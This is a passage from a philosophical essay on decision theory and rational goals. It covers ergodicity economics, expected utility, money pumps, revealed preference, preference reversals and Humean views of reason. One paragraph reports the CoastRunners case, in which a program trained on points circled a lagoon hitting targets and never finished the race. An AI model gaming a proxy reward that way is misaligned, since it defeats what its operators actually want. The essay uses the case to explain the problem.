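The physicist Ole Peters thinks examples like this reveal a mistake at the foundation of decision theory. He calls a quantity ergodic if its average over many imagined players equals its average over time for one player. Wealth in this game isn't ergodic, since the average over players grows while a single player's wealth almost certainly shrinks. Peters and Adamou (2018) argue in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* that the average over imagined players is irrelevant to someone who will live only one life. They propose that people should choose whatever makes their wealth grow fastest over a long time.

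The right calculation then depends on how wealth changes. Wealth grows fastest under the option with the highest expected wealth when gains and losses are additive, and under the option with the highest expected logarithm of wealth when they are multiplicative. The second case gives Bernoulli's scale without any claim about what money is worth to a person. Peters and Adamou show that Cramer's square root fits an intermediate case, in which swings grow with wealth, but less than proportionally. Peters and Gell-Mann had already concluded in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) that "no utility function is needed".

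Peters and Adamou sum up their criticism in the slogan "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". This is a fair criticism of someone whose utility equals her wealth and who takes the bet every round, since she is almost certain to end up with very little. But someone whose utility is logarithmic in wealth would refuse the bet, so the criticism doesn't apply to her. Peters and Adamou consider it a weakness that expected utility theory permits either scale and gives no reason to choose one.

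### The economists' reply

Doctor, Wakker and Wang reply in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem* (2020) that expected utility is a way to rank options before anyone knows how they will turn out, and was never meant to be an average over time or over people. The ranking can be sound even if nobody receives the average. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, for example, considers both rain and sunshine, though she will get only one of them. Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage all defended expected utility without mentioning repeated play.

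They also give a counterexample to judging by growth. A woman with 10,000 dollars must choose between two processes that last three rounds. The first divides her wealth by 1,000 in each round, so she is certain to end with less than a cent. The second multiplies her wealth by 10 in each round, except for a one in 10,000 chance of dividing it by 10 to the power of 200,000. This gives her a better than 99.9 percent chance of ending with ten million dollars.

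To compare average growth, we count how many zeros each process adds to her wealth per round:

- First process: −3
- Second process: 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000 = about −19

The first process has the better growth rate, but almost everyone would choose the second. Peters could reply that three rounds aren't the long run, and that over tens of thousands of rounds the disaster would almost certainly happen. His mathematics would still be correct, but his advice would be bad for the woman, who has only three rounds. Bernoulli's logarithm gives her the same bad advice. An expected utility theorist can choose a scale on which losing almost everything is only finitely bad, but Peters can't choose the scale once he knows how her wealth changes.

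Doctor and colleagues add that people don't live to maximise their final wealth. They want to avoid large temporary falls in income and to spend more while raising children. If the woman with two offers has no savings and her pay simply adds up, she would maximise growth over time by choosing the start-up every year. She would then expect to live on 20,000 in nine years out of ten, which may be unbearable however large her lifetime total.

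Peters's theory also predicts that people will become more cautious when gambles multiply their wealth than when gambles add to it. Meder and colleagues tested this in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) by giving the same people both kinds of gamble, and found the predicted increase in caution. According to Doctor and colleagues, who discuss a preliminary version, participants made 312 choices with each kind, and the experimenters then carried out ten picked at random. The critics object that multiplying gambles are also harder to assess, and people tend to avoid risks they can't assess. The result therefore supports the prediction, but it doesn't show that participants were trying to make their wealth grow, and even if they were, it wouldn't follow that they should.

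Samuelson had criticised growth as a goal long before this dispute. In 1956 the scientist John Kelly showed that maximising the expected logarithm of wealth makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, and gamblers and investors adopted the rule. In the game above, the player who risks a quarter each round has a 96 percent chance of finishing richer than the one who risks everything. Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, denied that such near-certainty makes a strategy best for everyone. Someone who values every dollar equally would prefer to risk everything, because the fortunes in the other 4 percent of cases are so large.

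In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) accepts Samuelson's mathematics but recommends Kelly's rule for many long series of favourable bets. He reports a simulation of 1,000 gamblers who each started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, with an average profit of 14 percent on the amount staked. Under Kelly's rule, the median final amount was $17,269, but 130 gamblers failed to make a profit and one finished with $18. When they staked half as much, the median fell to $8,043, but only 46 failed to make a profit and the lowest final amount was $145. Choosing between these results depends on how bad it would be to lose nearly everything, which a utility scale is supposed to measure.

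It might seem simpler to choose whatever will more probably leave one better off. Samuelson's 1963 paper shows that this rule can lead in a circle. Consider three options:

- X: a 51 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 49 percent chance of losing 10
- Y: no change
- Z: a 51 percent chance of losing 1 and a 49 percent chance of gaining 10

X is more likely than not to beat Y, and Y is more likely than not to beat Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z beats X unless X gains 1 and Z loses 1, so it beats X 74 percent of the time.

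### Allais's two choices

If the long run can't justify the average in a single choice, the best remaining support is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which relies on the independence axiom. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which many people violate it. Imagine a hundred numbered tickets, one of which will be drawn:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
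|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | Nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | 5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because they would rather be sure of a million, and D over C, because an 11 percent chance feels much like a 10 percent chance and the prize is five times larger. No utility scale fits both choices. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of winning nothing, one million and five million. If A has the higher expected utility, then:

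u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0). If D is better than C, the same steps give 0.11 u(1) < 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0), which contradicts the first inequality.

The table shows where the conflict comes from. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. If we cover that column, the first choice is identical to the second. Savage chose A and D when he first met the problem, then arranged it this way and decided one of his choices had been a mistake.

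Others think the covered column matters. With B, someone who draws ticket 1 gets nothing when she could have been certain of a million. If we count this as a different outcome, "nothing, with regret", then choosing A and D fits a utility scale. But Maurice defended his circular holidays the same way, and the defence needs the same limits here. It also doesn't apply to someone who expects no regret and cares only about being safe.

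### Weighing the worst cases more heavily

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends such people in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She thinks that a person's utilities and probabilities don't settle how much she should care about the worse outcomes of a gamble compared with the better ones. People may reasonably differ about that, just as they differ about what they want. Her rule starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. With outcomes x₁, x₂ and x₃, from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility is:

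u(x₁) + r(chance of at least x₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(chance of x₃) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)]

The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. It never decreases as the chance rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so that an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of the improvement's value.

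Suppose someone with this r assigns a utility of 0 to winning nothing, 1 to winning one million and 2 to winning five million. Option B offers a 99 percent chance of at least one million and a 10 percent chance of five million, so it scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.

| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
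| D | 0.20 | 0.02 |

She chooses A and D, as many people do, without any redescription of the outcomes.

The main objection to Buchak's rule is that it can lead a person to make a plan she won't follow. Suppose the organiser offers the first choice in two stages. If the draw falls among tickets 12 to 100, the woman wins a million. If it doesn't, she chooses between a million for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of five million. Beforehand, she plans to take the certain million, because that plan amounts to option A. But if she reaches the second stage, the gamble scores (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 and the certain million only 1, so she will gamble.

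If she foresees this, she will pay a small fee in advance to remove the later choice. She will then have a million minus the fee, whatever the draw, when she could have had the whole million by choosing it at the second stage. Someone who maximises expected utility never needs to pay such a fee, because the independence axiom keeps her later choices consistent with her plans.

A defender can say that she should make a plan and keep to it, or that the fee is a reasonable price for self-control, like a smoker throwing away a full packet. But the smoker thinks his later craving is foolish, while the woman expects to apply the same rule at the second stage, with nothing wrong in her reasoning. The objection is serious, but it applies only to people who can't keep to their plans.

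### How a money pump works

The argument about her fee belongs to a family that began with money pumps like the one that threatened Maurice. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, a buyer compares each pair of cars by whatever stands out most, which makes her preferences circular. She prefers the blue car to the red one because it is faster, the green car to the blue one because it is safer, and the red car to the green one because it is more beautiful. She owns the red car, and a dealer offers to exchange it for the blue one, then the blue for the green, and then the green for the red, charging 100 each time.

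This pump works only on a buyer who doesn't look ahead. If she knows which offers are coming, she can see that she would exchange the green car for the red one at the end. Accepting the green car therefore means ending up with the red one. She prefers the blue car to the red, so she keeps the blue one, having paid 100 for a car she likes better than her own.

In 2020 the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published a pump that exploits foresight. Suppose the buyer has no car, and the dealer announces these offers in advance:

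1. She can take the red car for 100, or wait.
2. If she waits, she can take the green car free, or wait again.
3. If she waits again, she can take either the blue car or the red car free.

She reasons backwards from the last stage, where she would choose the blue car over the red. That makes the second stage a choice between green and blue, and she would take the green. So at the first stage she would get the green car if she didn't buy the red one, and she prefers the red enough to pay 100 for it. But she could have had the red car free by waiting twice.

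The argument assumes that she knows the offers and expects to follow her preferences at every stage. She could avoid the loss by sticking to a plan to wait for the free red car, but at the last stage she would have to take the red car although she prefers the blue one. The argument also assumes that the red car bought for 100 is worse for her than the same car free. That assumption is more secure than any comparison between cars, because whichever car she gets, she prefers another. It would fail only if she cared about how she got the car, so that getting a red car after refusing a green one was a different outcome.

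Arkes and colleagues found no example of anyone being exploited repeatedly in this way, and a sensible buyer might avoid such dealers. The argument doesn't depend on her meeting one, because it is meant to show that her preferences can lead her to a result worse by her own standards than another she could have had, even if she has no false beliefs.

### Can someone exploit incomplete preferences?

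The woman who can't rank law and music has no circular preferences, but she might still lose out. Suppose she is offered the legal career with the extra 1,000 a year. She doesn't prefer it to music, so she may exchange it for a place at a conservatoire. She doesn't prefer music to the legal career without the extra 1,000 either, so she may then exchange music for that. She would end up with a job definitely worse than the one she gave up.

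Unlike the car buyer, she isn't pushed into any exchange, because she could also refuse each one. Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that the problem remains, because rational preferences shouldn't even permit her to take every step towards a result she considers worse. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that she can protect herself by never choosing an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up law with the raise, she would refuse law without it. She would never have to act against a preference, since she doesn't prefer the lower-paid legal career to music.

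The dispute is then about whether past options should matter. Gustafsson relies on the principle that what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what the person can still reach. Thornley's policy violates this principle. Imagine that the woman and her twin sister both have places at the conservatoire, and each is offered the lower-paid legal career. If only one of them turned down the raise to get her place, the policy forbids her to accept the offer but permits her sister to, even though they have the same preferences and options.

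That is odd, but it isn't clearly irrational. The principle is natural for someone who can rank all her options, because she can use her ranking to decide what to do next. Someone with gaps in her ranking has to make some choices without it, and remembering what she gave up is a modest way to avoid waste. The pump gives her a reason to do this, but not to invent a preference between law and music. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, many people reject completeness on the related ground that rationality constrains the judgements people hold but doesn't require them to have a judgement about everything.

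### What the arguments leave open

Someone who accepts all the axioms must give each outcome a single number, its utility, and rank gambles by their average utility. The support for the axioms is uneven. Money pumps make a good case against circular preferences. Their case against Buchak's rule is weaker because it depends on how people handle their own plans, and their case against incomplete preferences is doubtful.

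None of these arguments restricts what the utilities measure. If one woman satisfies the axioms, so does a second woman with exactly the opposite preferences, whose utility is −u wherever the first's is u. She too ranks every option, has no circular preferences and satisfies independence, so no dealer can pump money out of her either, provided we count her losses in whatever she wants. If the first woman wants her neighbours to flourish, the second wants them to suffer, and each will choose the gamble with the highest average on her own scale. Peters's measure does favour one of two people with opposite aims, but only because he assumed at the start that both should want more wealth.

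## How can a person's goals be found out and stated?

A woman who wants her neighbours to flourish and a woman who wants them to suffer can both choose well, given their own goals. To judge how well either one chooses, we have to know her goals, and the obvious way to find them out is to watch what she does.

### Reading goals off behaviour

Samuelson turned this method into a theory in 1938, and economists now call it revealed preference. If a woman takes a red car when she could have had a blue one at the same price, she has revealed a preference for the red car. She is consistent if she never takes the blue car when the red one is available. If all her choices fit a single ranking, an economist can assign higher numbers to the options she ranks higher and call those numbers her utilities. As *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, this reverses the classical order,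 in which economists started with a preference, such as a preference for pleasure, and judged choices by it.

The attraction of looking only at a person's behaviour is that nobody has to guess what is in her mind. The economist Ian Little, quoted by Martins, wrote in 1949 that it must be possible to explain consistent behaviour without referring to anything except behaviour.

Sen (1977) objects in *Rational Fools* that if people's goals are inferred from their choices, almost everyone succeeds by definition. An egoist, a "raving altruist" and a class-conscious militant all appear to maximise their own utility, provided they are consistent. A man who means to stop drinking but pours himself a whisky every evening is also consistent, so on this theory he is getting what he most wants.

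Sen thinks the theory assumes too little, because there are ways to learn what people want besides watching what they choose, such as asking them, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise between someone's own welfare and other considerations. A woman who takes a safe job because her father begged her to hasn't shown that she expects to be happier there. The blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes his complaint that economists use one ranking to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. He says that anyone with no use for these distinctions must be "a bit of a fool".

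Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went further and argued that behaviour alone cannot even show whether someone is consistent. The polite guest's circular choices of fruit seem inconsistent only to an observer who doesn't know about manners.

An observer can also misunderstand what someone is choosing between. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) gives the example of someone who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, stacked in alphabetical order. He picks A because he likes taking the top file, without reading either one, but to an observer he seems to think A is the better candidate. A more extreme example in the paper is a person who clearly ranks his options by value but always picks the lowest, perhaps because of a mental problem or a bad rule of thumb. Because his choices are consistent, a revealed preference theorist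 would conclude that he wants the exact opposite of what he does want.

### Perfect pursuers and perfect bunglers

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They were studying computer programs that learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies to any observer. They describe a person using two functions:

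- A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, and represents her goal.
- A planner p turns any reward function into behaviour, and represents how she pursues goals, including all her biases and mistakes.

Her policy, π, is what she would do in every situation. A planner p and a reward function R fit her if p(R) = π.

Now define another planner, −p, which does with any goal what p would do with the opposite goal, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If we give −p the opposite of her goal, the minus signs cancel:

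(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If p pursues every goal perfectly, −p bungles every goal perfectly, and both explanations fit everything she does. Suppose the traveller to Glasgow always takes the train that arrives at eleven, never the one that arrives at two. At least four explanations fit:

| Her goal | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To arrive by noon | She takes the best means to her goal |
| To arrive after noon | She takes the worst means to her goal |
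| None | She takes this train whatever her goal is |
| To do exactly what she does | She takes the best means to her goal |

Watching more journeys wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. The ambiguity is also worse than the arbitrary zero and unit of a utility scale, which never affect how she ranks her options. It is worse because she succeeds every time under the first explanation and fails every time under the second. Someone trying to help her without assuming anything about how she plans can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible helper.

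Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the explanation that a person pursues a goal competently over the explanation that they have the opposite goal and bungle it perfectly, however far-fetched the second seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning a program for a goal and a planner into a program for their opposites takes little more than two minus signs, so the two explanations are almost equally complex.

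The last two explanations in the table do even better by this measure. Any correct account of the traveller's goal and planning contains enough information to generate her behaviour, so a program that generates the behaviour and adds "no goal" is about as short as any that fits. A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. They prove their claims about short programs for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that realistic accounts are longer, though they argue for it at length.

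### Assumptions that could settle it

An observer can choose between these explanations only by assuming something that behaviour doesn't show. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. Revealed preference theorists assume that people take the best means to their goals. Many programs that learn from behaviour rely on a weaker assumption, similar to Helzner's formula, that people usually choose what they value more but sometimes slip at random. This doesn't allow for a mistake that someone makes every time, so the man with the whisky would still seem to want it. Other researchers build in a particular failing, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimate its strength along with the person's goals. If the man hides the bottle every morning, they can infer that he wants to stop drinking.

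An assumption about how someone chooses can also make sense of behaviour that looks inconsistent. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who first rules out any hotel that has fewer stars than another and costs more, and then applies some further rule to the rest. Suppose she is considering these hotels:

| Hotel | Stars | Price per night |
|---|---|---|
| Aster | 5 | 200 |
| Birch | 4 | 100 |
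| Cedar | 3 | 120 |

She takes the Cedar when offered only the Aster and the Cedar, but she takes the Aster when the Birch is also offered. No single ranking fits both choices. With all three on offer, she first rules out the Cedar because the Birch beats it on stars and price, then takes the Aster because she likes it more than the Birch. Rubinstein and Salant show that an observer who knows she chooses in two stages can use her choices to construct a pair of rules that explains them.

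People judge one another's goals and failings all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to human observers too, so they conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation. For example, we assume the traveller is competent and wants to arrive by noon, and we are almost certainly right.

We don't need to choose between the explanations just to predict which train the traveller will take. In *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, Moscati (2023) defends economists who say that people behave as if they were maximising something, but who don't claim that this is what goes on in people's minds. But to say whether the traveller got what she wanted, we have to choose an explanation.

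### Asking people what they prefer

Asking a person what her goals are may not reveal them. Her answers are also behaviour that we have to interpret, and someone who bungles everything might always say the opposite of what she means. Even if we assume that people are sincere, their answers can conflict.

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave students pairs of bets like this one:

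| Bet | If it wins | If it loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

In one experiment, 173 students chose between a safer bet and a long shot in each of six pairs. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Psychologists call this preference reversal.

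No money was at stake in that experiment, and economists suspected that the students hadn't tried very hard. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) reported experiments openly designed "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Some participants played for real money. To encourage honest prices, the experimenters drew an offer at random and bought the bet at that offer if it was at least as high as the participant's price. A participant who set her price too high might miss an offer she would have liked, while setting it too low might mean selling the bet for less than it was worth to her.

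| Choices that the participant's own prices contradicted | No money at stake | Real money |
|---|---|---|
| When she chose the safer bet | 56% | 70% |
| When she chose the long shot | 11% | 13% |

Paying people had not made the reversals go away.

Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, explains why this is awkward for the standard theory of choice. Suppose a woman chooses the safer bet but prices it at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. If all her answers are accurate, she prefers the long shot to $4 in cash, $4 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot, so her preferences form a circle, as Maurice's did. Otherwise her answers depend on how the experimenter asks the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people setting a price start from the amount they could win, here $16, and don't lower it enough, whereas people choosing between bets pay more attention to the chance of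 winning.

### Badly measured or made up?

The woman may have a definite ranking that at least one of the questions measures badly. If people chose and set prices with equal accuracy, random mistakes would lead them to choose the safer bet but price the long shot higher as often as they chose the long shot but priced the safer bet higher. But in Grether and Plott's experiment with real money, the first contradiction was about three times as common as the second.

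Slips could still explain this if they were more common in one task. Suppose 80 people out of 100 really prefer the long shot, everyone's prices are accurate, and each person has a 30 percent chance of choosing the wrong bet:

| | Prices the safer bet higher | Prices the long shot higher | Choices contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the safer bet | 14 | 24 | 63% |
| Chooses the long shot | 6 | 56 | 10% |

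These percentages are close to the observed ones, but it is hard to see why people would make mistakes so often in a simple choice and never when they name a price. More recently, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) examined reversals on the assumption that preferences themselves are partly random, and Collins and James (2015) combined random choice with the effects of how people have to answer.

Practice seems to reduce preference reversals. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) tested the effects of incentives, repetition, feedback and markets, which Collins and James credit with reducing the number of reversals. Reversals also became rare in the trading experiment that Arkes and colleagues reviewed. We would expect this if people had a ranking all along and needed practice to express it.

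But people may have no ranking of the two bets until someone asks, and then make one up from whatever the question brings to mind. Lichtenstein and Slovic came to favour this view, and called a later collection of papers *The Construction of Preference*. On this view, trading taught people to form a ranking and keep to it, rather than uncovering one they already had.

The experiment with social security numbers suggests that each view is partly right. People with higher final digits offered more for everything, so the amounts seem to have been largely made up. Yet nearly all of them offered more for the better of two wines. The reversal experiments deliberately used bets with almost equal average payoffs, and hardly anyone would reverse a preference between winning $16 and losing $16. People seem to have stable goals in outline, but when experimenters press them for exact figures, they often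 make up an answer on the spot.

### Correcting people's answers

Many economists treat inconsistent answers as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have preferred without those mistakes. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, want to judge people's welfare by what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Critics call this preference purification.

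Some corrections are easy. The woman about to drink petrol wants gin, and would thank anyone who told her what was in the bottle. Other corrections depend on a theory of what counts as a mistake. The woman with two job offers would join the start-up only if it had at least a 15 percent chance of success, which gave the safe job a utility of 0.15. Suppose an economist concludes from her other choices that she treats a chance of p as if it were p². Prospect theory, a leading psychological model of risky choice, allows for distortions of this kind.

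If the economist considers the distortion a mistake, he will remove it. The safe job's corrected utility is 0.15², or 0.0225. The start-up's expected utility is still 0.1, more than four times as high. Her "true" preference is then for the start-up, although she has said she would take the safe job. Buchak would regard the same p² as a reasonable attitude to risk and would not correct the woman's answer. The economist can't tell from his data whether he or Buchak is right.

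*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that purification relies on a false picture of the mind, in which a rational agent with complete and consistent preferences is trapped inside a psychological shell that interferes with its choices. Consider a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. Economists who purify his preferences try to work out which he would take if he made no mistakes. But he may know all about cake and fruit, reason perfectly, and still be more tempted by whatever he sees first. In that case, his preference would still depend on the display after any mistakes were corrected.

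Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, answers that purifying a person's preferences doesn't require an inner agent, a perfectly rational process inside her that already produces the purified ones. An economist can instead ask what her preferences would be if they met the standard of structural rationality, the coherence among a person's attitudes that the swimmer lacked.

This is a better account of what purification could be, but it often won't produce a single answer. Someone who chose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one can become coherent by changing either the choice or the price. An economist who decides for her which to change adds something to her goals. The correction is more convincing if she learns of the conflict and makes that decision herself.

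### Turning a vague goal into a definite one

Some goals are too vague to discover by watching or asking, because the person hasn't yet settled what she wants. The woman with two job offers might sincerely say that she wants a good career, but that doesn't help her choose.

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai argued in 1962 that people do deliberate about ends. In the 1970s David Wiggins gave a more generous reading of Aristotle, in which the things that contribute to an end include whatever the end would consist in. A woman who wants a good career, for example, has to decide what would count as one before she looks for ways to bring it about.

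Henry Richardson developed this idea in the 1990s and called the process specification. A person specifies a goal by adding details, such as when, where or how she will achieve it, in such a way that anything that satisfies the new goal also satisfies the old one. The woman might proceed like this:

| Her goal | What would count as failure |
|---|---|
| To have a good career | Nothing definite |
| To have a career doing skilled and useful work that pays enough to raise a child | Work that is unskilled or useless, or pay that is too low |
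| Within five years, to be designing medical devices that hospitals use, earning at least 45,000 and getting home by six on most days | Missing any of these after five years |

She can now compare her offers. The safe job pays enough, but it fails if it is in insurance and offers no route into design. The start-up might lead to what she wants if it makes heart monitors, even at only 20,000 this year, as long as she can live on that for a while. She has also learned that she needs to know about the hours, which she could not have learned from either salary.

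Richardson requires the details added to a goal to be relevant to the original goal. "A good career in a building with a red door" is more definite than "a good career", but the door has nothing to do with why she wanted a good career. Wiggins wanted a specification that people can put into practice, so if no hospital will buy devices from small firms, she should think again about what a good career could be for her.

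Richardson judges the new goal mainly by how well it fits with everything else the person wants, once she has been willing to revise both. If she hopes to raise a child, getting home by six makes her goals fit together better. But people can also achieve a good fit by lowering their ambitions. Suppose she fails to get a promotion and decides that promotion was never part of a good career. She may have come to understand better what she wanted, or she may just be consoling herself. It matters why she changed her mind, as it did with the swimmer who persuaded herself that she needn't register.

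More than one specification may also fit a person's other goals, which leaves room for choice. Her twin sister could specify the same vague goal as running a small law practice near their parents, and that might fit her other goals equally well. The sisters would then have different standards of success, though both first stated their goal in the same words.

### When a measure replaces the goal

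The woman might find it simpler to aim for the highest salary she can get. That goal is definite and easy to check, but it doesn't specify what a good career is, because a highly paid career can still be bad. Salary is a proxy, something people measure because it tends to go with what they want.

The computer game CoastRunners provides a well-documented example of what can go wrong. Players race boats around a course, aiming to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way, not for progress around the course. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play by rewarding it for points, expecting a high-scoring program to race well too. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet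 the program scored about 20 percent higher on average than human players.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite this as a case where the reward did not match what the program's operators wanted. Points were a reasonable measure of racing for people trying to finish, since those players passed the targets on the way. But the program selected for points alone, so nothing kept it to ways of playing in which a high score also meant racing well.

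The same can happen to someone who chooses jobs by salary. Among the jobs she would ordinarily consider, the better-paid ones may well be more skilled and more secure. But if she searches widely for the highest salary, she is more likely to find a job that pays well because few people can stand it. Her list of requirements could fail her too, because a job could meet all of them and still make her miserable. She would then have reason to doubt that the list correctly described a good career, but only if she remembered that a good career was what she wanted.

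## Can reason assess the goals themselves?

The woman who worked out what she meant by a good career can say which job offer serves it better. She can still ask whether a good career is worth wanting, and she can't answer that by adding more detail to the goal. According to a long tradition in philosophy, she can't answer it by reasoning either.

### Hume on reason and passion

David Hume gives the classic statement of this view in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argues first that reason alone, without a "passion" (his word for any emotion or desire), never moves anyone to act. Reason can work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and it can discover causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. If he didn't care about anything the money could do, the total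 wouldn't move him. Similarly, learning that one thing causes another can't influence someone who is indifferent to both.

Hume thinks it follows that reason can't oppose a desire, because only a contrary impulse could hold a desire back and reason has no impulses of its own. He concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

His other argument bears more directly on goals. A belief can be false because it represents the world, but a passion doesn't represent anything. Being angry is a state, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, and such a state can't be true or false. A passion can therefore conflict with reason only through a judgement that accompanies it, when the person believes in something that doesn't exist or is wrong about how to get what she wants. If she has made neither mistake, reason can't justify or condemn her passion.

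Hume accepts that someone can, without going against reason, prefer the end of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, choose his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness, or prefer what he admits is the lesser good. Even when a passion rests on a false belief, strictly speaking only the belief is unreasonable. If someone longs for a fruit because she thinks it is delicious, and then learns that it isn't, her longing stops without a struggle.

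People often feel that their reason is fighting their desires. Hume's explanation is that some passions, such as kindness to children and the love of life, are so calm that we mistake them for reason. On his view, a father who badly wants to go to a party but stays home with a sick child is torn between a lively passion and a calm one.

The argument about representation rests on the doubtful assumption that only something that represents the world can be contrary to reason. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, point out that it is irrational for a person to fear something she knows to be harmless, even though she need not have any false belief about it. They also compare intentions to an architect's blueprints, because people use both to change the world, not to describe it. If only representations could be contrary to reason, no intention could be irrational.

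John Broome's example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how much that would excuse. A hotel guest knows that the building is on fire and that she can escape only through an open window. She intends to live, but sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach her. She has no false beliefs, so Hume can't fault her. Some scholars infer that he was sceptical about all practical reason and never held the view now named after him, though others dispute this.

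### What a Humean can still criticise

Most modern Humeans do find fault with the hotel guest. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, calls this kind of position neo-Humean, to separate it from Hume's own. On his version, a person's reasons depend in the end on what she values for itself, and reason can't assess those final goals in themselves. It can assess a good deal else. His example is Amelia, who has an overbearing mother, and he varies her story:

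| Amelia's situation | What a Humean can criticise |
|---|---|
| She keeps making remarks that start quarrels with her mother, although she doesn't want to quarrel | Her conduct works against her goal |
| She wants a healthy relationship with her mother and tries to get one by keeping the peace, but only standing up to her mother would work | She is pursuing the wrong means |
| She wants a healthy relationship for its own sake, but it is out of reach, and trying for it uses up the time she needs for everything else | Having this goal costs her too many of the others |

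In the middle case, Amelia isn't irrational if she had no way of knowing that peace wouldn't help. But she would still do better to change course, because she wants what will actually improve the relationship, and peace won't. A Humean can criticise misinformed desires in the same way. The woman who was about to drink petrol wanted the contents of the bottle only because she thought it held gin.

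In the last case, the Humean does criticise a final goal, but only for its effects on Amelia's other goals. If wanting a better relationship took none of her time, he would have no complaint. He has even less ground for criticising someone with a single overriding goal. The madman who wants a nuclear war more than anything else, and knows which button to press, isn't neglecting anything he cares about more.

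### Would the desire survive the facts?

Some philosophers have tried to assess final goals without assuming that any particular goal is good. They describe a procedure and call a goal rational if a person would still hold it after going through the procedure.

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) gives the psychological version. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can and at the moments when they matter, while nobody praises her, blames her or appeals to values. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy. A desire is rational if it would survive the process and irrational otherwise.

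Suppose a dog bit a man when he was four, and he still wants to avoid every house with a dog in it. He knows that most dogs are harmless, so he has no false belief to correct. But the aversion would probably weaken if he dwelt on that fact each time he felt it. Brandt thought that many other desires would fade in the same way, including those that people pick up from their parents rather than from experience, and those that early deprivation has exaggerated. Someone who grew up poor, for example, may still crave money when she has more than she can use.

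These results are plausible, but the procedure measures how a mind reacts to facts, and a desire can fade even when nothing is wrong with it. Allan Gibbard objected that someone who vividly pictured what was going on inside other diners' bodies might lose any wish to eat in company. The wish would then be irrational by Brandt's test.

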